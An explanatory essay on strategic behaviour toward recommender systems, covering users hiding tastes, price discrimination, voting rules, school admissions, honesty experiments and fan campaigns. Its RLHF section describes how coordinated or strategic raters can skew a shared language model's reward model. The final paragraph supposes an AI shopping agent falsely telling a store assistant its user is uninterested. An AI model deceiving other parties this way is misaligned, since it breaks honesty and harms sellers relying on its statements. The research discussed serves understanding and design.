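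Each punk fan who avoids pop makes the system more likely to misclassify punk fans who don't, because listening to pop becomes stronger evidence that a user isn't a punk fan. Haupt and colleagues prove that, in a population with two groups, a member of a group that distorts its behaviour would do at least as well, and possibly better, if the group's other members behaved naturally.

In this example, Nora would be better off with no personalisation. If the service recommended pop hits to everyone, she could play whatever she liked and expect 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4, and country fans would still like 90% of what they heard. But the service would have to know in advance that both groups like pop.

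### Can the system remove the incentive?

Haupt and colleagues propose three remedies. One is to train the system as if the minority were larger than it is, for example by duplicating its members' data. The system then recommends punk in more of the doubtful cases, and Nora can play some pop with less risk. But more country fans also get punk, and their loss may exceed her gain. The engineers also have to decide whose data to duplicate, and they can identify the minority only from behaviour that its members may have adjusted.

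Another remedy is an automatic incognito mode. The service truthfully promises that playing certain items, such as pop hits, won't affect recommendations. Nora can then enjoy pop freely, but the service has less evidence about listeners who have played nothing else. If it sends country to all of them, Nora's expected total falls to about 1.1, roughly half of what she got by skipping pop, because the learning phase is so short that she will usually play no punk. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that a gain in the learning phase can bring a loss afterwards, and here the loss is much larger than the gain.

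The service could also change what it shows new users. Ideal items would please nearly everyone and still separate the groups clearly, but these qualities tend to conflict. Pop hits are popular but don't help tell the groups apart, and a punk song that does would annoy most of the people who hear it. No type of content in the example is better than another on both counts, so the service has to trade some of one quality for more of the other.

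Haupt and colleagues see more promise in likes, follows and similar buttons because they don't force people to choose between enjoying an item now and protecting their later recommendations. Nora can play a pop hit and leave it unliked. They conclude that a system can use such feedback without accounting for strategic behavior. That goes too far, because people in the music-player experiment changed how often they used the buttons when told that likes counted. Still, Nora can use a button to steer her recommendations without missing a song she likes.

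### What it means to trust a recommender

In *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trust in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and Madry (2022) model recommendation as a repeated game. At each turn, the platform chooses what to recommend, the user chooses how to respond, and each receives a payoff. They define a user as trusting the platform if her best long-term strategy is to behave naturally at every turn.

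Behaving naturally is not in a user's interest when she wants to keep a personal fact from the platform, such as her height from Facebook. The platform represents her tastes as a list of numbers, much like Nora's position among the songs, and estimates them from how long she spends on each item. One of these numbers corresponds to the fact she wants to hide. She enjoys good recommendations, but the closer the platform's estimate of that number is to the truth, the more she loses. Natural behaviour would make the estimate accurate, so she skips items that would reveal the fact, including some she would like. Skipping them also distorts the estimates of her other tastes, which makes all her recommendations worse.

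The platform can restore trust by showing her only items that have no bearing on the sensitive number. It can't learn the number from her responses to those items, so she can respond naturally. This works better for someone hiding her height than for someone hiding a taste she wants to indulge. If Nora doesn't want the service to record that she likes punk, it would have to avoid showing her any.

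The model also gives privacy more weight than most people probably would. The privacy loss grows without limit as the estimate approaches the truth, so even a slight concern for privacy eventually outweighs any amount of enjoyment. Natural behaviour may still be best for someone who would let Facebook know her height in exchange for a better feed.

Another user in the same paper sometimes wants a silly comedy and sometimes a serious drama, depending on her mood, but never a mixture. She watches whatever suits her mood, while the platform treats her as having one fixed taste. It may settle on the average and offer films that are half comedy and half drama. Or it may enter a feedback loop, recommending more of one genre and collecting more evidence that she likes it, until it caters to only one mood. In both cases she does better to use the service only in her more common mood.

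Even if the platform learns that she has two tastes, it still has to guess which mood she is in tonight. If she can tell it, she has no reason to lie, and it wastes no recommendations on the wrong mood. Cen and colleagues propose in their 2023 paper that platforms offer several algorithms, and cite Twitter's personalised, chronological and trending feeds. They also mention anecdotes of people keeping two YouTube accounts, which provides much the same choice but takes more effort.

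The 2023 paper adds a second condition to the definition of trust. Cen and colleagues call a platform κ-trustworthy if strategic behaviour gains the user nothing and natural behaviour gives her an average long-run payoff of at least κ. The first requirement resembles incentive compatibility, and the second ensures that the service is worth using. If a service recommended only videos that everyone disliked, users would have no reason to behave strategically, since ignoring every video would be the best policy both now and later, but it would be odd to call the service trustworthy.

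Trust in this sense depends on incentives, not feelings. Someone who hasn't noticed that a platform serves her badly may behave naturally on it, and someone else may hide things from a platform that would have treated her well. A platform can also be trustworthy for one person and not another. For example, the service that assumes a single fixed taste works well for someone who only ever wants comedies.

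### When people regret what they watch

All these models assume that people benefit from the items they choose. When this is false, behaving naturally can work against their interests even if the system predicts their choices perfectly.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a recommender system to a party host. A guest finishes a bowl of chips, and the host infers that she wants more and refills it. She finishes that too, then goes home wishing she had eaten less. The host meant well and observed her behaviour correctly, but her behaviour didn't show what she wanted on reflection.

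Kleinberg and colleagues describe a viewer as having two selves. System 1 is impulsive and moves on to the next video whenever it finds the current one entertaining enough. System 2 is reflective and wants to stay only while the time is well spent. The model treats System 2's preferences as the viewer's true ones. Three quantities describe the content:

- Moreishness, p, is the probability that System 1 finds an item entertaining.
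- Span, q, is the probability at each step that System 2 will go on getting value from the session.
- Value, v, is the average benefit per unit of time.

If p is 0.9, the user watches an average of nine entertaining videos before a dull one gives System 2 a chance to stop watching. If q is 0.5, System 2 stops getting value after about two videos.

A platform that sees only how long people stay can't easily tell whether a change to its content has raised p or q. Either change lengthens sessions, because a higher q gives viewers more reason to stay and a higher p makes it harder for them to leave. A well-meaning platform that maximises viewing time may therefore make its users worse off. In the model, viewing time can rise steadily and then collapse when people quit "cold turkey", because System 2 no longer expects the platform to be worth using. Viewing time is a better guide for some other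 content, such as calculus tutorials, where the most-watched one may well be the best.

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks what it would take for a person with inconsistent preferences to steer the system. In this model, System 2 decides whether to start an item, and System 1 decides how long to continue. The system maximises the time people spend, which creates a conflict of interest. One example is a person who wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her.

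Suppose the singer holds her attention for 20 minutes at a time and calm music for 10. If she always accepts the singer, the system gets the most listening time by offering her nothing else. To change this, she has to refuse the singer more than half the time, so that the singer's expected listening time falls below 10 minutes. Each time she refuses, she gives up some benefit she would have gotten from the singer's songs.

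Let r_a be the benefit of the tempting item and r_b the larger benefit of the one she wants on reflection. If she accepts the tempting item, she gets r_a now and in every later round, because the system keeps offering it. If she refuses, she gets nothing now but r_b from the next round on. Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on γ, the weight she gives to the next round compared with the present one. Shirali turns this into an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) rounds, so a γ of 0.9 means that she looks about ten rounds ahead. Refusing pays only if

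1/(1 − γ) > r_b/(r_b − r_a).

If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 5, she has to look more than two rounds ahead for refusing the singer to benefit her. If the singer is worth 9, she has to look more than ten rounds ahead, because she loses 9 by refusing and then gains only 1 a round. A less patient person accepts the singer every time, and her losses keep growing. A more patient person loses a fixed amount at the start and then gets the music she wants.

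This condition applies when so many other people want the singer that the system plays her songs by default. If enough people want calm music, it is the better choice for the system because they are ready to refuse the singer, and no special foresight is needed.

Shirali finds that a small button can reduce the foresight required. Suppose the listener can click to show that she doesn't want the singer, at a cost c in effort. The click reveals what kind of session she wants, so she no longer has to refuse every one of the singer's songs. She can accept almost half of them and still leave the system better off playing calm music. The horizon she needs falls to

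[r_b − (s × r_a − c)]/(r_b − r_a),

where s is the time that calm music holds her divided by the time that the singer does, or 0.5 here. With benefits of 10 and 9 and a click that costs 1, she needs to look 6.5 rounds ahead instead of 10. If the click were free, she would need 5.5. Although Shirali calls this costly signalling, the cost itself doesn't help. The saving comes from having a way to express her wishes that doesn't require her to give up as much music.

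The size of the saving depends on the system responding correctly to the click, and the model assumes that the system knows how each type of user behaves. In practice, users sometimes had to press "Not interested" buttons several times before they noticed a difference. The model also assumes that people know which items are good for them, but a listener who hasn't realised that the singer distracts her has no reason to refuse.

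When the listener skips a song by a singer she loves, she hides that she would enjoy it at that moment, but she gives the system better evidence of what she wants to hear while she works. If she behaved naturally, her choices would reflect her impulses but mislead the system about what she wants on reflection.

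## What happens when a stated preference affects a price or other people?

The services in those models did better when their users enjoyed the recommendations. But a shop that sets each customer's price by how much she seems to want something earns more from a customer who shows her enthusiasm. She can gain at the shop's expense by misstating her preference, which is guile. Guile can also benefit someone when several people's reports are combined into one decision that affects them all, though the other people then bear most of the loss.

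### A film that costs fans more

Suppose a film is worth 10 to Nora, and an online shop charges 9 to customers who look like fans and 4 to everyone else. It recognises fans by the trailers they watch. If Nora watches the trailers she likes, she pays 9 for the film and comes out ahead by 1. If she skips them and presses "Not interested", she loses enjoyment worth 2 but pays only 4, which leaves her ahead by 10 − 4 − 2 = 4. Pretending to be indifferent gains her 3 and costs the shop 5 in revenue.

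Better software would have removed Nora's reason for skipping a cat video she wanted to watch, because she and the service both wanted a good feed. In the shop, better software leaves her worse off if she is honest, because it is more likely to recognise her as a fan and charge her 9.

She may find it easier to hide her interest than to lie about it, and a shopper who can hide it has little reason to lie. If she watches the trailers in a private browsing window and the shop can't connect them to her, she pays 4, keeps the enjoyment and comes out ahead by 6 without sending a false signal.

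Nora's pretence also gets her the low price only if few other fans copy it. Suppose 60 of the shop's 100 customers are fans like Nora, and the film is worth 5 to the other 40. If all the fans pretend, the shop can no longer tell the groups apart. It could charge everyone 4 and take in 400, or charge everyone 9, sell only to the fans and take in 540. The second price brings in more, so the fans pay 9 after missing their trailers, and 40 people who would have bought the film for 4 go without.

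Charging everyone the same price would remove the incentive to hide interest, and so would a promise never to use viewing history in setting prices, if customers believed it. Shoppers who don't know that their interest affects the price also have no reason to hide it. Listeners in the music-player experiment adapted to what they had heard about the algorithm, so these shoppers' candour is weak evidence of how they would behave if they found out.

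Boutilier and colleagues expect everyone in a recommender system to be self-interested, but they expect more strategic behaviour from providers, such as musicians and vendors, than from users. A provider's income depends on what the system does. A user has a similar stake once her signals affect what she pays.

### One setting for three people

Averaging the flatmates' requests for the shared speaker rewarded exaggeration, while taking the median didn't. The same is true if Omar, Priya and Nora share a streaming account and each tells the service how frightening its films should be, from 0 to 10. Omar's ideal is 2, Priya's is 3 and Nora's is 7. Honest reports average 4, but Nora can raise the average to 5 by reporting 10, which brings it closer to her ideal and further from Omar's and Priya's. The median is 3 whether she reports 7 or 10.

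Omar and Priya may notice and exaggerate too. If they both report 0 while Nora reports 10, the average is about 3.3, and none of them can get closer to their ideal by changing their report. The result is quite close to the median, but the service can't tell from reports of 0, 0 and 10 what anybody wanted.

The median avoids this because it doesn't depend on how far Nora's ideal is from the others'. She would get 3 even if her true ideal were 10 and she found mild films unbearable. Rules that don't reward exaggeration often also leave out real strength of feeling, which is a problem when one person cares much more than the rest.

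If the three are choosing between a horror film, a comedy and a documentary, they might rank them in any order, so taking the median no longer works. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that in that case, any rule for choosing the film will sometimes reward a false ranking if it lets each film win, doesn't use chance and doesn't always follow the same person.

Relaxing the theorem's conditions can make honesty safe. With only two options, a majority vote is incentive compatible, because voting for the film you like less can only help it win. Choosing the median relies on restricting which rankings people can have. Drawing one person's ballot at random and following it is also safe, since each ballot either decides the outcome or has no effect.

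The theorem shows only that in at least one situation a voter could get a result they prefer by lying. It doesn't show how often such situations arise or whether the voter would recognise one. It also concerns people pulling a shared choice towards their own tastes. When people also share the cost of something, they may instead understate how much they want it, which is the free-rider problem.

### Raters who train a shared language model

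Developers often train the large language models behind chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. Because millions of strangers may use the resulting chatbot, a rater with strong political views has a reason to overstate them that she wouldn't have when rating songs for herself.

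*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such ratings as the product of a mechanism, since the developer's choice of raters and rules determines which preferences get recorded. It adds that raters may be inattentive or ideologically motivated. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers. It cites a theoretical result that standard training can amount to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option one point for every option a voter ranks below it.

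Suppose two raters rank four answers A, B, C, D, while Nora ranks them B, A, C, D. Honest rankings give A 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 points and B 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so A wins. If Nora moves A to the bottom of her list, A falls to 6 and B wins with 7. She gets her favourite by falsely claiming to prefer C and D to A.

Other training methods estimate how strongly each rater feels and choose the answers with the highest total benefit. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a rater can exploit these methods too. ("Strategyproof" is another term for incentive compatible.) In a version of the paper's example, Omar cares only about brevity and Priya only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 for brevity and 0 for warmth.

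| | Benefit to Omar | Benefit to Priya | Total if both are honest | Total if Omar claims to dislike warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Omar doesn't mind warmth, but by rating as if he disliked it, he cancels out his own support for A. The system switches to B, so Omar gains 0.25 and Priya loses 0.5. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, one strategic rater among many can make the trained model almost worthless to the group. In the proof, she exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody, including her, actually cares about.

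Reward models can tolerate a lot of random error in their data. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers at random in a set of human comparisons. Swapping 10% of them lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and one model still scored above 61% when 30% were swapped, against 50% for guessing. Raters who share an aim could do more damage, because their errors all push the model the same way instead of partly canceling out as random errors do. The small drop is also a concern because it is unlikely to alert anyone checking the quality of the data.

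### The cost of making honesty safe

Developers could train models with a method under which no rater gains from lying, but the resulting model may bring raters much less benefit overall. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k raters, any such method will in the worst case achieve at most 1/k of the total benefit of the best policy, or a tenth with ten raters. They treat training as a vote and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that the method must either follow one fixed rater, whose wishes may be the opposite of everyone else's, or choose between two fixed answers, both of which may be nearly useless.

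They get around this by adding an assumption and accepting that honesty is only approximately a rater's best strategy. Their method estimates how much each rater values each feature of an answer, with a range of uncertainty, and takes the median across raters for each feature. It then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable medians within that range. A rater can still gain a little by lying, because errors in the estimates can shift the median, but the limit on her gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it.

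The added assumption is that developers can vary the features independently, for example by making answers shorter without making them colder. The paper contains proofs but no experiments, so it doesn't show whether real raters lie or how well the method would work on them.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach, in which raters in effect vote separately on every question. Suppose the first of two answers is worth d more to Priya than the second, and the model gives the first with probability p. Compared with a coin toss, her benefit from that question is d × (p − ½), and her total benefit is the average over all the questions people ask. If d is positive, she wants p as high as possible, so she can't do better than vote honestly as long as a vote for the first answer never lowers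 p. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't prevent this, because each vote has only two options and Priya's benefits from different questions add up.

One such rule picks a rater at random for each question and gives the answer she prefers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that ordinary training on pooled ratings produces a model that does much the same thing on average, provided that raters judge the same mix of questions that users later ask.

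This makes honesty the best policy only if raters always choose the answer they prefer. In the usual model of human choice, they sometimes don't. If an answer is worth 0.4 more to Priya than its rival, she chooses it about 60% of the time. She could increase her influence by choosing it every time. She would be exaggerating, but few people would call it a lie, since each choice would match her actual preference.

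These results differ from Kleine Buening's finding that existing methods reward lying because the two papers analyse different systems. A method that maximises total benefit gives extra weight to a rater who seems to care a lot, whereas in the pooled training that Wojtowicz and colleagues model, nobody can contribute more than one vote to a question. Their proof also assumes that the model varies its answers in line with the votes, so it doesn't automatically apply to a chatbot that always gives the top-scoring answer.

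Equal votes can produce bad outcomes even when everyone is honest. Suppose nine raters each gain 1 from an answer and a tenth loses 20. The group loses 11 overall, but a rule that copies a random rater will give that answer nine times out of ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from such rules can be arbitrarily large when a few people feel strongly and most others lean slightly the other way.

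In practice, the loss may be much smaller. The random-rater rule lost only a limited part of the achievable benefit when tested on four sets of choices that people had made. These concerned allocating kidneys, distributing donated food, trolley problems (which ask whom a vehicle should hit) and chatbot answers, the last with 2,387 raters. But the random-rater rule, ordinary training and a rule that maximised the total benefit each left some of the chatbot raters worse off than if the model had chosen at random. The analysis assumed that the recorded choices were honest, so it estimates how much benefit is lost by protecting against lies, but not how many raters lied.

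People's preferences about different qualities may also depend on each other. Stanford's *Aggregation* points out that a very helpful answer may carry some risk of harm, so a rater may want more helpfulness only up to the point where answers become dangerous. If the features developers measure don't capture this dependence, taking a separate vote or median for each feature may not give her what she wants, and she may have a reason to misstate her view of one feature to influence another.

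An alternative is to pay raters. Peer prediction schemes pay each rater according to how her answers relate to other raters' answers, and can reward truthful answers even when nobody can check them. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. A payment would also have to outweigh what the rater hopes to gain by influencing the model, which may be a lot if she cares about politics.

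People who disagree may not have to share a model. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) simulates users who tend to choose an AI model close to their own political position. Each model then shifts towards the average feedback of the users who chose it. The simulated users report their positions honestly, apart from random error, so the models could drift apart politically without anyone exaggerating. Because each model follows an average, a real user could still pull it towards her position by exaggerating, as Nora did with the streaming account. She would have less reason to if sorting had left her among people who mostly agreed with her.

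### Schools that rewarded a false ranking

The theory predicts that people will misstate their preferences when they know doing so benefits them. Some of the best evidence comes from school admissions, because the stakes are high and families have to write down their preferences.

Until 2005, each Boston public school considered the children who had listed it first before any others, and every place it gave out was final. Suppose Maya's parents value Oak at 10, Elm at 8 and Ash at 2. Oak is so popular that she has a one in five chance of getting in if she lists it first, while Elm will take her if she lists it first. If her parents list Oak first and she doesn't get in, Elm will already be full and she will go to Ash. An honest list is therefore worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 on average, while putting Elm first is worth 8.

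Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, found that some parents ranked schools strategically, paying close attention to how many places each school had, while others didn't. In July 2005, the city's school committee voted to switch to deferred acceptance, under which schools hold places provisionally and can give them to later applicants with higher priority. If Oak turns Maya down, she can compete for Elm as if it had been her first choice, so her parents lose nothing by listing Oak first.

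Fairness was one of the main arguments for the change. *Gaming the Boston School Choice Mechanism in Beijing* quotes the school system's planners as saying in 2005 that an incentive-compatible system "levels the playing field" by reducing the harm to parents who don't strategise. When Maya's parents take a place at Elm by listing it first, a child whose parents honestly listed Elm second may lose it. Maya's parents would probably consider this a sensible way to fill in the form, but it meets the definition of guile because they misstate a preference and gain at another family's expense.

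Like Boston, Cambridge had school assignment rules that rewarded strategic ranking, and Agarwal and Somaini (2018), in *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports*, found evidence consistent with families doing it. They show that analysts can still recover families' true preferences if circumstances vary enough, for instance when something changes a family's chances of admission without changing its tastes. An engineer might similarly learn something about users' preferences from strategic clicks, but only with a good model of the users' strategy.

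### Misstating a preference with nothing to gain

People also misrank when the rules give them no reason to. New doctors in the United States get hospital training posts through the residency match, which is designed so that applicants do best by ranking hospitals honestly. Rees-Jones's *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* surveyed graduating students at 23 medical schools, and 17% said their ranking had not been truthful. Only 5% gave strategy as the reason. Strategic misranking was more common among men, students with weaker academic records and those applying to more competitive specialties.

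*An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match* (2018) reports a similar result from an experiment that didn't rely on self-reports. Rees-Jones and Skowronek recruited 1,714 medical students just after they had taken part in the match and gave them a comparable matching task with real incentives. In this task, 23% of the students misrepresented their preferences, even though reporting them truthfully was their best choice.

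*Strategic Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment* studied applicants who could rank the same place with and without funding. Some misranked these options, although they knew that nobody would publish their rankings and that funding was a sign of ability and came with no obligations. Weaker applicants did this more often. In a laboratory experiment, expecting to be less desirable made people misrank more. They may have thought that modest requests improved their chances, or wanted to avoid the disappointment of being turned down.

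An incentive-compatible mechanism therefore doesn't guarantee that people report their preferences truthfully. Many misrankings do the applicant no harm, since they involve places she had no chance of getting, but an analyst who takes the list literally will still misjudge what she wants. Recommender systems may have the same problem, because a user who has learned to distrust feeds may keep clicking strategically even on a service that would serve her better if she stopped.

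These applicants aren't guileful either, because they gain nothing by misstating their preferences, and some lose by it. A count of false signals would not distinguish them from Maya's parents.

### How much money people give up to stay honest

Researchers have measured honesty more directly by giving people a financial reason to lie. In a common design, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives more money for a higher one. Researchers can't tell whether a particular report is true, but they know how often each number should come up, so they can estimate how much a group lied.

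Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies of this kind, covering 270,616 decisions by 44,390 people in 47 countries. They put the results on a scale where 0 is the average payoff if everyone is honest and 1 is the payoff if everyone claims the highest amount. The average was 0.234, so people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the top payment were a dollar and honest people would average 50 cents, participants would average about 62 cents.

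Larger rewards made little difference. The maximum gain from lying ranged from a few cents to 50 dollars, and an extra dollar changed the average by at most 0.005 on that scale. People who reported repeatedly lied slightly less. In almost a dozen of the studies, the money came from another participant instead of the researchers, and people behaved very similarly.

*The Truth About Lies*, a meta-analysis of 565 experiments with 44,050 choices, found that dishonesty did depend on the size of the reward and on the effects on other people. It covered a wider range of tasks, including games in which one participant sends another a message that may be false. The disagreement matters for recommender systems because a false signal can leave other users worse off, and the gain can range from a better song to a much lower price. The meta-analysis also found more dishonesty in laboratories than in the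 field, so laboratory estimates may be too pessimistic for everyday life.

Abeler and colleagues then ran their own experiments, with more than 1,600 people, to find out why participants were so honest. In one, people drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn the outcome that paid more. When the researchers raised the chance of that outcome from 10% to 60%, the share of people who falsely claimed it rose by almost 30 percentage points. The odds shouldn't matter if people disliked only the act of lying, so the result suggests that they also care about looking honest. A claim to have won is less suspicious when most people win.

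In another experiment, a computer made the draw, so the researchers could check the true result. People overclaimed significantly less, even though they were anonymous and faced no punishment. Changing people's beliefs about how often others claimed the higher payment made no difference. Only two of the explanations that Abeler and colleagues considered fitted all the results, and both combined a wish to be honest with a wish to appear honest.

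### Honest people or honest incentives?

Ordinary listeners may behave honestly because they dislike lying or because they have nothing to gain by it. The two explanations predict different behavior only when a false signal would benefit them, as in the film shop. If Nora had been honest only because she had no incentive to lie, she would pretend as soon as the saving exceeded the cost. She might instead pass up the 3 she could gain if she dislikes lying enough.

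The die-rolling experiments suggest that people are averse to lying, since many participants turned down money they could have taken without anyone finding out. But Boston parents who understood the old school assignment system misranked schools when doing so helped their children, so incentives also seem to matter. These results are consistent if people treat a school ranking form as a move in a game and a report of a die roll as a statement of fact.

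Clicks and likes are probably closer to the form. Nobody asks Nora whether she is a fan, and she skips the trailers without stating anything, so she may not feel that she is lying. Typing "I'm not really interested in this film" to a shopping assistant is more like reporting a die roll. Aversion to lying may therefore protect systems that ask people what they want better than it protects those that infer it from behaviour.

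The wish to appear honest probably protects a shop less than it protects a researcher. People want to appear honest to those whose opinion matters to them, and the participants in these experiments were reporting to people. Nora may not care what pricing software infers about her character, and she may feel even less responsible if a software agent does the browsing for her. Pretending not to care about a film also doesn't stand out, because most customers don't care about it. In the urn experiment, people lied more when the false claim was an ordinary one.

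However, people can only be tempted by a gain they know about. Participants in the die-rolling experiments knew exactly what each number paid, while a shopper would have to suspect that the price depended on her behaviour, guess which behaviour counted and change it in time. This suggests that people don't try to cheat recommender systems today mainly because they have no incentive to, or at least none they know of. If the gains became obvious, aversion to lying would probably keep some of them honest.

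How much an honest majority helps depends on how the system combines people's signals. If a quarter of a shop's fans pretend to be indifferent, the shop loses money on that quarter and can otherwise carry on as before. An honest majority gives less protection to a shared language model trained by a method that rewards exaggeration, because a single determined rater can sometimes change the result for everyone.

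## What can organised groups and software agents do that a single user cannot?

A single listener has little influence over the songs that strangers hear, compared with a rater who helps train a shared language model. Her likes are a few signals among millions, and software recommends a song only if enough evidence supports it. A group of listeners can supply that evidence together. An AI agent instead helps one person by stating her preferences for her, and it may state them less honestly than she would.

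### Enough listeners to pass the threshold

In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata model users who interact with something they don't care for so that the system will show it to people who do. The system starts with a table of every user's rating of every item and keeps only the strongest patterns in it. This simplification represents the limits on what a real service can learn about its users.

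Suppose a service has 100 listeners and two songs. Ninety country fans rate the country song 1 and the punk song 0, and ten punk fans do the reverse. The strength of each pattern is its singular value, which here is the square root of the number of fans, or about 9.5 for country and 3.2 for punk. If the software discards any pattern weaker than 4, it discards the punk pattern and recommends the country song to everyone.

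Now suppose some of the country fans start rating the punk song 0.8.

| Country fans who take part | Strength of the weaker pattern | Song recommended to punk fans |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | Country |
| 1 | 3.3 | Country |
| 12 | 4.1 | Punk |
| 90 | 2.4 | Country |

One country fan acting alone achieves nothing, but twelve acting together get the software to recommend the punk fans' song to them. The twelve still hear country because they rated it higher than punk. If all ninety take part, the campaign fails because every country fan appears to like punk almost as much as country, and the software can no longer tell the two audiences apart well enough. The paper's formal guarantee allows for this by subtracting an amount that grows with how much the participants like the same popular item. The guarantee is therefore stronger when participants' tastes vary, and it is too conservative to cover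 this small example, where they all love one song.

Fedorova and colleagues argue that users have a reason to join an effective campaign if they care even slightly about the minority, since their own recommendations don't get worse. This is a good reason for the group to act but a weaker one for each member, because if twenty country fans were taking part, any one of them could stop without changing what anybody heard. The model also leaves out the time each participant spends playing songs they don't like. People who join large campaigns probably have other motives, such as loyalty to an artist or the pleasure of taking part.

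The platform gains too, even if the campaigners mean to protest against it. With twelve campaigners, the number of listeners who get their favourite song rises from 90 to 100. The sum of all ratings, a measure of engagement that the platform may value, rises from 100 to 109.6.

The result that no user ends up worse off depends on several assumptions. In the main version, the majority and minority like entirely different items, each listener the campaign helps likes only one item, and the system recommends one item to each person. An appendix relaxes some of these conditions. Campaigners must also rate the promoted item below their own favourites. If the country fans rated punk 1.2, the software would start recommending it to them. The result also covers only users, not the country musician, who loses ten recommendations.

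The researchers also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers keep virtual bookshelves. They first trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books. They then altered the data as if 80% of the readers of popular books had each shelved a book by one of ten little-read authors and interacted with one of those authors' older titles, and trained the model again. They tested both models on readers who really had shelved the promoted books. The original model recommended the right book in 47 of 149 cases, and the retrained model in 145. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The results did not improve further when each campaigner interacted with the older work of seven authors instead of one. Few real campaigns could recruit 80% of a site's mainstream readers, but the researchers expect fewer would be enough.

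### Sixty playlists in a million

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, tested much smaller groups. They used a public version of the software that the streaming service Deezer uses to suggest songs to continue a playlist, and trained it on a million playlists by Spotify users. In their simulation, a group of fans wants to promote a new song. Each fan chooses where to add the song in a playlist she owns, adds it once, and changes nothing else.

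A song's position in a playlist matters because the software learns which songs tend to follow others. If the new song comes after a hit, it competes with all the songs that thousands of other people have played next. But nearly half the tracks in the data appear in only one playlist. If a fan puts the new song straight after the rarest track in her playlist, that playlist may be almost the only evidence of what should follow that track. The software then ranks the new song highly for playlists with similar music.

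Larger groups can instead place the song just before popular tracks, so that many playlists train the software to recommend it at similar points. This only starts to work when the group controls about 0.1% of playlists, because the software suggests a fixed number of songs and doesn't recommend a song that ranks just below the cutoff.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measure success as amplification, the share of other people's playlists that receive the song as a recommendation divided by the share of playlists the group altered. When fans placed the song after a rare track in about 200 of every million playlists, amplification averaged 22.8, so the software recommended it for about 46 in every 10,000 new playlists. When the same number of fans put it in random positions, the software never recommended it. With about 2,000 playlists, amplification was 10.7 for placement after rare tracks and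 4.3 for random placement. Altering as few as 60 playlists could produce an amplification of up to 25.

Fans would need to know which tracks are rare, and a streaming service doesn't publish its training data. The researchers used the play counts shown on Spotify's website as a substitute. With these counts, a group with 1% of playlists had more than 85% of the effect it would have had with perfect information, and a group with 0.1% had about half.

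The campaign did little damage to other listeners' recommendations. Even for groups with more than 3% of playlists, fewer than 15% of the promoted song's recommendations displaced a song the listener would have wanted. The songs that lost recommendations ranged from obscure to popular, and no artist appeared to suffer much more than the rest. The researchers suggest, as an illustration, that an amplification of 25 could raise an artist's income from $40 to $1,000, but this treats extra recommendations as extra plays.

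A fan who adds a song she loves to her playlist isn't misstating her taste, even if she chooses its position strategically. The country fans in the other model do misstate theirs, but for the benefit of strangers. Neither group is guileful in the sense of gaining at someone else's expense, though both take recommendations away from other artists. It would be guile if a musician paid the fans to say they liked a song they disliked. The researchers acknowledge that the playlist method would work just as well for a famous artist, or for one person who controlled enough playlists.

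Real fans might have less success than the simulated ones. The simulation used randomly chosen playlists, so the promoted song appeared among many kinds of music. An artist's actual fans are likely to have similar tastes, so their playlists might reach a narrower audience. The Spotify data, from 2010 to 2017, showed no sign that anyone was using such strategies.

### Real campaigns and invented users

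People have organised cruder campaigns. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* cites a May 2020 CNN report about TikTok users who protested, in solidarity with Black creators, against what they saw as censorship. It also cites TikTok book communities whose members deliberately interacted more with marginalised authors' content. A 2021 study by Karizat and colleagues describes users who believed TikTok suppressed posts by marginalised people and interacted with those posts to counteract it.

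Taking part can be quick. One respondent to the 2025 survey behind the paper liked, shared, saved and commented on a woman's fundraising video on TikTok after seeing her ask for help spreading it. These cases show that ordinary users try to influence what strangers see, but outsiders can't tell whether the campaigns worked because they can't compare the recommendations people received with those they would have received otherwise.

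A seller without fans can mount a shilling attack, which uses fake profiles and ratings to make a system recommend a particular item. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner note that these attacks often harm the company running the system considerably. The attacker doesn't have to keep a fake user's playlist pleasant to listen to, so she can distort it as much as she likes. Such attacks are clearly deceptive, but they are evidence about people with something to sell, not about ordinary listeners. A service that counted false signals without removing the fake accounts would overestimate how many of its users were deceiving it.

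### Asking a machine to cheat

A person can also gain from false signals that an AI agent sends for her. Nora could save money at the film shop by hiding her enthusiasm, but she might be too honest to tell its shopping assistant that she isn't interested. If she instead asked an agent to get the film as cheaply as possible, the agent might tell the assistant that she isn't interested.

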